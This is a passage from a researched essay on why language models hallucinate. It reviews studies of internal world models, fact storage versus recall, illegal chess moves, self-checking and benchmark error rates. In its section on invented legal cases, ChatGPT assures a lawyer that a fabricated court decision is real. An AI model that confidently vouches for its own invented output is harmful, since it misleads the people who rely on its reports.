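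The signal shows whether a name is familiar, though, which is a weak proxy for whether the answer is true. Marcus could fairly reply that nothing in this mechanism checks the title after the model produces it. The Anthropic team said its tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the known-entity mechanism may cause many hallucinations or only a small share of them.

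### Game boards and street maps

Marcus wants a system to keep a record of how things stand and update it as they change, which is more than a signal that separates true statements from false ones. The best-known evidence for such a record comes from the board game Othello. Marcus grants that this evidence is solid, though he has also called the record an "alleged" world model.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in Othello from the list of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. After it had trained on 20 million computer-generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still made almost no illegal moves in games that began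 with the fourth.

Probes could read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate of about 1.7%. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe read a different board, for example with one piece flipped to the other colour. The network's predictions switched to the moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that position couldn't arise in a real game. The average number of errors in its list of legal moves fell from more than 2.5 to about 0.1. The network therefore had an internal record of the board, updated it after each move and used it to predict the next one.

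The original probes were small neural networks, so they might have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the model. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed most of this doubt in 2023, when they found that simple weighted sums could read the board if the labels were "mine" and "yours". Earlier simple probes had failed because they used the labels "black" and "white".

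Adam Karvonen (2024) found a similar result in chess, using a language model he trained on the text of real games. Probes could recover the board position from the model's activations, and changing the activations changed its moves. The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps predict whether the next move will be good. This counts against Marcus's claim that nobody had found such an internal model in a more complicated game. But Karvonen's model was small and trained only on chess, while Marcus's complaint is about chatbots, which have made illegal moves even though their training data included the rules.

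A network can also predict well with an incoherent map. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The models nearly always produced valid turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the map these directions implied, they found streets that don't exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets, which forced detours, cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, warns that such models could fail unexpectedly on similar tasks. An Othello network trained on random games passed the same team's tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games did not, possibly because experts rarely play the bad moves that reveal the full rules.

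The Othello network shows that next-token prediction can produce a world model in Marcus's sense, and the taxi models show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee one. In both cases the relevant facts follow from the text, as the state of an Othello board follows from the list of moves. A stranger's birthday, however, can't be worked out from the sentences that precede it. Keeping track of the situation a text describes helps a model stay consistent, but it doesn't establish whether the text is true.

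### Whether truth needs propositions

*Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophical article, argues that models hallucinate because they have no internal representation of propositions, the things that can be true or false. On this view, a language model represents meaning at the level of tokens, and a token such as "Paris" is neither true nor false until it is part of a claim. The article defines a proposition as something that has a definite truth value or probability, that can be found and changed independently of other propositions, and that training or design has linked to a state of affairs someone can verify.

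The article separates this "truth representation problem" from the "truth source problem", which is that neither training text nor users are reliably right. Solving one would not solve the other. A model trained only on true sentences might still be unable to represent them as true, and a model with perfect representations would be useless without accurate information. This useful distinction matches the one between an internal signal and a live connection to the facts.

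The article's best evidence comes from attempts to edit individual facts. In one experiment, researchers corrected a model that had named Namibia as the capital of Namibia. The model then answered Windhoek, but it also became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. Changing one record in a database does not alter the others, so the experiment supports Marcus's premise that a language model has no separate store of facts. It also shows why correcting errors one at a time is risky.

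The article goes too far when it describes hallucination as a void in which "the very notion of truth never enters the process". It acknowledges that researchers have found directions related to truth, but doesn't explain why changing those directions changes what a model asserts. It also wrongly says that post-training creates the middle layers in which others have looked for propositions. Those layers take shape during pretraining, and Marks and Tegmark found their truth directions in base models.

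Its definition is also stricter than truth tracking requires, because a system can track the truth whatever format it uses to store facts. Human brains probably don't keep each belief in a separate place either. A network could therefore fail to store facts independently and still answer reliably, in which case the lack of propositions would not explain its errors.

The article's remedy is to give each basic proposition its own direction in the network, at right angles to the others, so that developers could change one without disturbing the rest. The idea comes from the early work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the most basic facts are independent of one another but later abandoned the view. The article presents the proposal as a research programme and leaves open whether anyone could build it. One difficulty is that many ordinary facts are connected. If Australia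 moved its capital to Melbourne, a model should also change its answers about where the parliament meets and where foreign ambassadors work, but not its answers about Moscow. Separate directions would keep the answers about Moscow unchanged, but the system would still need a way to work out which other facts to change.

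## Errors on facts and rules that were in the training data

Marcus also makes a narrower claim, that language models can't keep their output consistent with their training text. Thousands of web pages give Harry Shearer's birthplace, and the rules of chess are just as easy to find, yet chatbots have got both wrong. To test this claim, researchers have to compare errors with the training text and then work out whether a model failed to store the information or failed to use it.

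### What remains of the training text

A trained language model stores parameters, not its training text, so it has no documents about Shearer to look up when a user asks about him. Meta trained Llama-3-70B on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter, so the model could not have stored all the text word for word, and most of it remains only as an effect on the model's predictions.

A model can therefore fail to learn a fact that is in its training text. It can also learn a fact but fail to use it in an answer if the question differs too much from the passages where the fact appeared.

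### Tracing errors back to the text

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models, split them into small claims and checked each claim automatically. They then searched large collections of training text for some of the false claims and sorted the errors into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact was in the training text.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was there, or a correct one that the model took out of context.
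- Type C: neither was there.

The mix of error types depended on the subject. When Llama-3-70B wrote programs, it tried to import 29 packages that don't exist in the public Python index. Of those names, 21 appeared in C4, a large collection of web pages, so these were type B errors. Some were names of files on a programmer's own computer, which can be imported only there. When models gave the wrong college for a US senator, C4 usually contained the right one, so most of those errors were type A.

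The researchers also asked about meetings that could not have happened, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. Three models often described such meetings. The two people's names rarely appeared together in any document, so the models had evidently not copied these stories from a source.

Summaries are a stricter test because the model is given the source. Only about 3% of the statements in GPT-4's summaries were false. Among 100 false statements from the better models, 83 misreported the source and 17 added outside information.

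These models date from 2023 and 2024, and only one of them, OLMo, has public training data. For the others, C4 and a similar collection served as substitutes for the actual training data. A type A label also does not show whether the model ever learned the fact.

### Facts that models store but don't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but can't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage leading up to a fact, typically about 100 words, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable responses to either task were correct.

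To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two in each direction. For example, a model might be asked where Oasis played their first gig and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model had to get a majority of its answers right on each question.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered without reasoning first, and 11–12% when they reasoned. Failed recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors and an even larger share in stronger models.

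Part of this gap comes from the definitions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would pass at least one of two storage tests 99% of the time but all four recall tests only 66% of the time. The definitions can't explain everything, though. GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts even when the questions followed the same direction as the original text.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share they had stored but couldn't recall grew, partly because only stored facts can count as recall failures.

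Rare facts were harder to recall than to store. Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors on rare facts to a lack of capacity. That explanation may still be right for facts outside Wikipedia, including those that appear only once in the training text, to which Kalai and colleagues' bound applies.

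The questions about Oasis test for the reversal curse. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer when asked what B is. Next-token prediction plausibly explains this, because training on the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" teaches a network to predict "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but not "Oasis" after "Boardwalk". A database holding the same fact can be searched by band or by venue, so this weakness fits Marcus's first premise, that models have no explicit store of facts.

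The curse is milder in recent models. GPT-5 recalled 74% of stored facts in the reverse direction, 9 percentage points fewer than in the original direction, and reasoning cut the gap to 2 points. When Calderon and colleagues offered multiple-choice options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. They conclude that the models hold the link in both directions. But a model given "Oasis" as an option could use the forward link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a reverse link exists. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model list candidates and test each one.

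### An answer that loses at the last step

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked inside eight small models of 1 to 8 billion parameters for right answers that the models had not output. They gave each model 500 factual questions. For those it got wrong, they tested whether the first token of the right answer was readable from its middle layers. The token counted as readable if it outscored a set of up to eight wrong answers of the same kind, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

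A trained probe could read the right token from the model's layers in 27–31% of failures. A control probe trained on random labels succeeded in 10–15%, so the real signal is considerably smaller than 27–31%. Other ways of reading the layers had similar success rates but often succeeded on different questions.

At its last step, a network gives every token a score, and greedy decoding picks the highest. If the right answer, Leeds, scores 11 and Manchester scores 12, the model writes Manchester. Ruscio and Thompson raised the network's support for the right token to the level typical of its successful answers. This put the right token first in 83–92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in less than 1%. But the full answer was right in only 30–38% of these cases, because the model still had to generate the rest.

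Making this change requires already knowing the answer, so it can't be used to correct errors in practice. The change also worked slightly less well when the right token had been readable in the middle layers, which is evidence against the idea that readable answers had nearly reached the output.

In 67–82% of failures, the network's average state across all the questions already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and this average preference tended to be stronger for tokens that are common in text. But removing the part of the signal most closely associated with token frequency corrected only 2–5% of failures. Reducing the advantage of common tokens is not enough if the right answer has too little support of its own.

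The experiment closest to Marcus's complaint about Shearer compared different layouts of the same question. For 18 to 45 questions per model, the researchers found one layout or instruction that produced the right answer and another that didn't. When they copied activations from the successful run into a late stage of the failed one, the first token of the right answer ranked highest in 56–89% of cases. With activations from a different question, it did so in at most 12%. Marcus says that small details of the context determine whether ChatGPT calls Shearer British or American, and in these small models, layout alone could determine whether a fact reached the output. Calderon and colleagues found that rewording questions had no significant effect on overall scores, but rewording could still fix some answers while spoiling others, so the two results are compatible.

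### Known facts that lose to a familiar association

A model can also recall two facts separately and still fail to use them together. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate: Testing Reasoning Against Priors*. In each question, the description fits both scientists except for one decisive fact. In one example, the model must decide whether a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model that follows the strong association between relativity and Einstein will wrongly choose Einstein.

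The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to reason only briefly, chose the wrong scientist 699 times, or 23.9% of the time. In 61% of those cases, it had answered both separate questions correctly. Across the four models and two reasoning settings, the models got both separate questions right in 36% to 80% of their errors and both wrong in at most 5.5%.

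When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. So the models could easily compare facts they were given. They had difficulty retrieving the right fact when it competed with the many other associations in a description.

Hu and colleagues explain this with a theorem about how often associations appear in training text. If the model ignores everything else, and the misleading association is 20 times as common as the right one, the model makes the wrong answer at least 20 times as probable as the right answer. But the theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two associations, which comes close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. A simple preference for famous names doesn't fit the results, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist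 was the more famous one. The researchers suspect that narrower associations, such as those between a person and a prize, cause the errors, but couldn't measure these without the models' training data.

Their second test required no recall of obscure facts. Someone wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. On 500 everyday questions of this type, Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong 3.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%. The researchers designed the questions as traps, so these rates don't measure how often the models err in ordinary conversation.

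For well-documented facts, then, large models fail mainly because they don't recall what they have stored. Extra parameters and text can add missing facts, but the strongest models are missing few facts from Wikipedia. This weakens the case for size alone more than the case for feedback and reasoning, both of which might improve recall. Marcus is right that access to stored facts is unreliable, but none of these experiments compared a language model with the explicit store he wants.

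### Chess

Chess is Marcus's favourite example of a model that can state rules but does not reliably follow them. In 2025 he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, and it correctly said no and explained why. But in a game that a reader sent him, ChatGPT's queen jumped over a knight. Marcus argues that models imitate the openings, which appear in countless published games, but make mistakes in the middle of the game, where most positions are new and there is nothing to imitate.

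At Marcus's request, the French computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one game, o3 tried to capture a knight with a pawn that was shielding its king from the opposing queen, which is illegal because it exposes the king. Acher provoked illegal moves from o3 after four and six moves. Later that year, he reported in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess* that a four-move sequence also drew an illegal move from both versions of GPT-5. Acher was looking for failures, so his games show that they were easy to provoke but don't measure how often they happen in normal play.

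*How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested models on the same 1,000 puzzles. Claude 3 Opus made illegal moves in 46.4% of them, GPT-4 in 18.3% and GPT-4o in 12.7%.

By late 2026 the best models rarely made illegal moves when they were shown the board. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* reports that 99.8% of first attempts were legal for Gemini 4 Carbon at the medium reasoning setting, and 99.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The site estimates that both play at about the level of a strong club player. The figure for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from only 13 games, so it probably represents one or two illegal moves. If a model makes 40 moves per game and each has a 0.2% chance of being illegal, about 8% of its games will include an illegal attempt.

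ChessBenchLLM gives models the current position and the full list of moves played so far every turn. They have to work out which moves are legal, but not remember where the pieces are. The results therefore provide little evidence about Marcus's main concern, whether a model can keep its own record of the board.

*ChessBench* (2026), a July report that Claude wrote from another leaderboard's figures, is less favourable. That leaderboard multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810, so at most 19% of its games did. This is consistent with its 99.7% in the other test, because a small error rate per move adds up over a game.

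The report concludes that the models have no adequate record of the board. Its main evidence is that a version of Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time by itself and 73% of the time when given a list of legal moves. But a player who knew nothing about the position could choose a legal move from that list every time, so the 27% of failures that remained must have another cause, such as not following instructions. *LLM CHESS* (2025) separated these problems and found that 62% of models' faulty responses contained no usable move, while 38% contained an illegal one. However, *ChessArena* (2025) also found significantly more illegal moves when models did not receive the list, so models do have difficulty working out which moves are legal.

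How well language models play chess also depends on how the game is presented. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight found that most models played terribly, but an older OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting played well. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Willison (2024) reports Dynomight's explanation that presenting the game as a conversation makes the moves much worse. If so, chatbots may have more chess ability than their games show, much as they store more facts than they recall.

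A model may not follow every rule in its prompt. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) gave models the rules of the board game Ludo. Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat made illegal moves less than 1% of the time, compared with about 40% for the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen-Plus averaged 4%, but it was wrong 43% of the time when a dice roll would have taken a piece past the finish.

Language models still make illegal chess moves in 2026, although such moves have become uncommon in the best models. Marcus's claim that no experienced player would jump a queen over a knight is fair, but people also make illegal moves, which is why the official rules of chess include a penalty for them. Scaling optimists predicted the improvement. Marcus can still point out that a conventional chess program of any size makes no illegal moves, because it generates its moves from an explicit representation of the board.

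### Whether a model can catch its own contradictions

When a model states a rule and then breaks it, its output contains a contradiction, so it might be able to detect the error without outside help. Longer reasoning often helps. On the questions about scientists, it reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. GPT-5.2's error rate fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini's rose from 2.5% to 3.2%.

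Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of facts that they hadn't stored. The models also gave more consistent answers after reasoning, so the improvement did not come from varied guesses that happened to include the right one.

Whether a model answers before or after it reasons also matters. One part of *HALoGEN* required models to answer yes or no before justifying the answer, on questions such as whether 7411 is a prime number. GPT-4 was wrong on 86% of them. A model that must answer first can't use its reasoning to choose the answer, and may then justify a wrong one.

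Another way to detect errors is to ask a model the same question several times and look for disagreement. If it writes Einstein five times and Fermi five times, the split is a clear sign of uncertainty. But if a misleading association produces Einstein nine times out of ten, a majority vote will select the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues tested detectors of this kind on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The two best-known methods, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.53, not much better than chance. A checker that could read the scientists' full profiles scored 0.987. Larger models might do better, but repeated sampling would still miss any errors they make consistently.

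Comparing answers to different questions is more promising. With only brief reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both separate questions correctly in 424 of the 699 cases where it chose the wrong scientist. A program that asked all three questions and compared the answers could flag these cases without any outside information. It might also raise up to 417 false alarms, because Claude sometimes chose the right scientist but got a separate question wrong. The program would also need a way to identify the decisive fact, which the researchers had built into the test. Hu and colleagues suggest such checks but have not yet tested them.

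A model can recognise an error and still fail to correct it. In Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?*, a blogger asked GPT-5 for a timeline of American presidents, and the result listed "Edward Wierdl" as the next-to-last. GPT-5 acknowledged that some names were fictional and offered to try again, but its next version ended with "Trumpp Joe", and the blogger gave up after the eighth version. The misspellings suggest that an image generator drew the timeline, in which case the part of the system that recognised the errors had little control over the part that made them. That explanation doesn't apply to chess. In December 2025, ChessBenchLLM recorded a game that Claude Opus 4.5 forfeited to GPT-5.1 after two illegal moves, although under the test's rules a model learns that its first attempt was illegal and gets a retry.

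## Error rates on tests and in everyday use

A model that has stored a fact but fails to retrieve it may give a wrong answer or decline to answer. Many headline figures don't separate these outcomes, because they report only the share of right answers or only the share of wrong ones. Whether errors have fallen as models have grown depends on what a test counts, whether the model could search the web, and what people asked it.

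### Right, wrong and unanswered

In September 2025, OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that each have one right answer. Both models answered from memory, without web search. The comparison appeared in the summary that accompanied Kalai and colleagues' original paper.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
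| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranked by accuracy, the older model wins by two points, but it made almost three times as many errors.

Abstaining at random would also reduce errors, so the lower error rate alone doesn't prove that GPT-5-thinking-mini is better than o4-mini at judging its own answers. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered only 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% of all questions right and 36% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it was better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold. It was still poor at this, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

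OpenAI chose SimpleQA's questions because at least one model had answered each of them incorrectly, so error rates on the test are weak evidence of how often models err on ordinary questions. The rates are useful for comparing models with each other.

### From TruthfulQA to GPT-5

The first well-known evidence on whether larger models are more truthful favoured Marcus. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror, and the popular but false answer is seven years of bad luck. People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model answered 58% truthfully. Larger models generally did worse. The GPT-J model with 6 billion parameters was 17 percentage points less truthful than a model in the same family with 125 million.

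Lin and colleagues explained this as imitation. A larger model predicts its training text better, including the mistakes people often repeat. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests. Small models also had an unfair advantage, because vague or irrelevant answers counted as truthful.

Post-training reversed the trend. In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings, gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as the original. The GPT-4 base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and most of GPT-4's improvement came from post-training. Scale alone had therefore done little to raise TruthfulQA scores by 2023, but the gains did not come from the symbolic methods Marcus proposed either.

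In April 2025, progress on a different test appeared to go backwards. PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test of facts about public figures. OpenAI's report on its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini gave these results, again without search:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The results partly support this explanation. Compared with o1, o3 gave 12 more right answers per hundred questions and 17 more wrong ones, so most of the extra answers were wrong. The error rate among the questions each model answered also rose, from about 25% to 36%. For o4-mini, a smaller model, a lack of stored facts is another plausible cause.

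The results for GPT-5, released that August, depend heavily on the test. On SimpleQA without search, the full-size reasoning model got 55% right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. This improvement was modest, and much smaller than the one in the small models. But when OpenAI gave both models web search and typical prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5's responses were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. This test is closer to everyday use, but the developer ran it and relied on another language model to check the claims.

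### Results from late 2025 and 2026

Since November 2025, the most useful public record of errors from memory has come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test asks obscure questions in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities, and gives the models no search tool. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three figures for each model:

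- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, which also include partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its accuracy is 60%, its hallucination rate is 50% and its net score is 40. The hallucination rate is easy to misread, because only a quarter of the model's answers in this example are wrong.

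When the test appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, although its hallucination rate was 88%. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54.

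The published figures make it possible to work out what share of questions each model got right and wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 6% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

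The last two rows come from a revised test without the questions that had become too easy, so they slightly understate the progress. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

In about a year, wrong answers from Google's best model fell from 41% of questions to 5%, while right answers rose only from 53% to 59%. Nearly all of the improvement came from declining to answer. If Gemini 3 Pro had withheld a third of its answers at random, it would have got about 35% of the questions right and 27% wrong, so Gemini 4 Carbon must have a fairly accurate signal of which answers it is likely to get right, and the signal must affect what it writes. This is strong evidence that a next-token predictor can be made sensitive to its own errors, at least on short questions. It does not show that the model checks each answer against anything, because a signal of how familiar a subject is, like the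 one Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, might be enough.

Training on the published questions is unlikely to explain the gains. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average difference in net score between public and private questions was only 0.2 points.

Other developers have improved less steadily. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, was the most accurate model at the time but had a hallucination rate of 86%. Money.it's column *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* concluded that frontier AI was not improving, only giving wrong answers more confidently. GPT-5.6 Sol, with a rate of 92%, supported that conclusion for a few months. Then Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had cut the rate to 51% and raised accuracy by four points.

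Hallucination rates have fallen in some newer Anthropic models and risen in others. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Opus 5 a hallucination rate of 50%, up 14 points from an earlier Opus model. Claude Fable 5.1 also did worse on this measure than Fable 5, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both on the original questions.

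Fable's answers changed less than those rates suggest. Per hundred questions, Fable 5 got about 65 right and 22 wrong, while Fable 5.1 got about 67 right and 24 wrong. The rate rose by nine points partly because the new model attempted more questions and partly because its higher accuracy left fewer questions in the denominator. The net score did not change. Anthropic found the same pattern when it compared Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, two models from the same generation as the Fables. On questions asked without reference material, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

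Repeated measurements of the same model can also differ. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a rate of 55% for Fable 5 at its launch in June, almost nine points below the September figure. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but a fall from 88% to 11% is far too large to be measurement error.

One test of the newest models, Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, sets 120 legal assignments and gives no credit for a document that contains a serious hallucination, however good the rest is. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. The models receive source documents for these assignments, so the test measures careful reading more than memory. A model can also fail for other reasons, for example by missing a requirement, so the pass rates don't show how often either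 model hallucinates.

### Size, post-training and reasoning time

Companies usually change several things at once when they release a new model, and they rarely publish its size. But some comparisons come close to isolating the effect of a single change.

A model's size mostly affects how many questions it answers correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a strong relationship between accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the number of parameters in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. But in one edition of its rankings, the model with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A model that small can't have stored many obscure facts, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question. It therefore tracks the truth hardly better than the program in the opening section that always answers "I don't know".

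Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose by about two points, while the hallucination rate fell by 38 points. A much larger network would probably have improved accuracy more, so the more likely cause is that Google used post-training to make the model abstain more often. Google's public figures don't prove this, but they fit the results for OpenAI's small models, in which accuracy stayed nearly the same and errors fell by about two-thirds.

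Reasoning time is easier to isolate, because users can run the same model at different settings. Adding more at the upper end makes little difference on questions answered from memory. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 68% at its highest setting and 67% at the next one down. Artificial Analysis' equivalent figures for GPT-5.5 were 57% and 56%, and GPT-6 Astra's net score was one point lower with more reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found much larger gains when they compared reasoning with no reasoning, so a model probably recalls most of what it can early in its reasoning.

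These comparisons partly support both halves of the optimists' case, scale and feedback. Scale has increased the number of facts that models get right, but it has not reliably taught them to decline questions they can't answer correctly. GPT-5.5 did well at recalling facts but badly at declining. Feedback seems able to teach models to decline, but the higher hallucination rates of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 show that an improvement in one model may not carry over to the next. A company that wants more right answers can get them by accepting more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* still gives accuracy twice the weight of a low hallucination rate in the firm's overall ranking of models.

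### Conversations, search summaries and news

Most people ask a chatbot more than a single trivia question. HalluHard, a test from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. The figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking were 53.8% and 38.2%.

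Larger models did better here too. Without search, Anthropic's small Haiku model had an error rate of 79.5%, the medium-sized Sonnet 65.6% and Opus 60%. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. More reasoning did not always help, because it led to longer answers with more claims to get wrong. A single-answer test would not show this effect. If a model halves its error rate per claim but makes three times as many claims, its answers will contain 50% more errors.

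Google's AI Overviews, which got Harry Shearer's nationality wrong, are a better example of everyday use because people see them without choosing to use a chatbot. The AI company Oumi ran SimpleQA's questions through Google search for the *New York Times* in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The summaries were right 85% of the time when Google used Gemini 2 and 91% after it switched to Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

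Over the same period, the answers became harder to verify. The linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. An unsupported answer may come from the model's memory and still be right, but the reader can't confirm it by following the link.

Some of the errors occurred even though the system had found the right page. Google found a website that listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but answered that there was no record of his induction. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism site but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. These mistakes support Marcus's prediction that errors will persist even when a correct source is available. They are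 better evidence than the Shearer anecdote because Oumi also counted the successes.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people usually search for. The second point is fair, since OpenAI selected the questions for their difficulty. The 9% error rate is therefore not an estimate for all searches, which include many easy questions and some harder than anything in SimpleQA. Oumi also used its own AI model to judge thousands of answers, and that model can be wrong.

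*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common was poor sourcing, in 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. One assistant still named Francis as the current pope months after his death.

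The 20% figure is the closest to a hallucination rate, though it also includes other errors, such as naming a dead pope as the current one. An assistant that makes that mistake either lacks what Reynolds calls live answerability or fails to use it. The journalists knew their subjects well and could see problems that an automatic checker would miss, but broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers and so had a reason to grade strictly. The study used the free versions available in mid-2025, so its figures don't describe the models of late 2026.

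### Invented cases and references

Some of the earliest documented harm involved lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, the plaintiff's lawyers cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. His ruling describes how one of them asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. That answer came from the same system that had made the error and drew on no outside information.

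Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained several hundred cases by the end of 2025. The database is good evidence that the problem is widespread and continued after the first cases made the news. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. An increase in cases could mean that models invent more, that more people use them, or that judges have started checking for invented material.

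A test with a known number of questions avoids this difficulty. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that search databases of real cases. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The tools date from 2024, but unlike the number of court decisions, these rates can be compared with the results of later tests.

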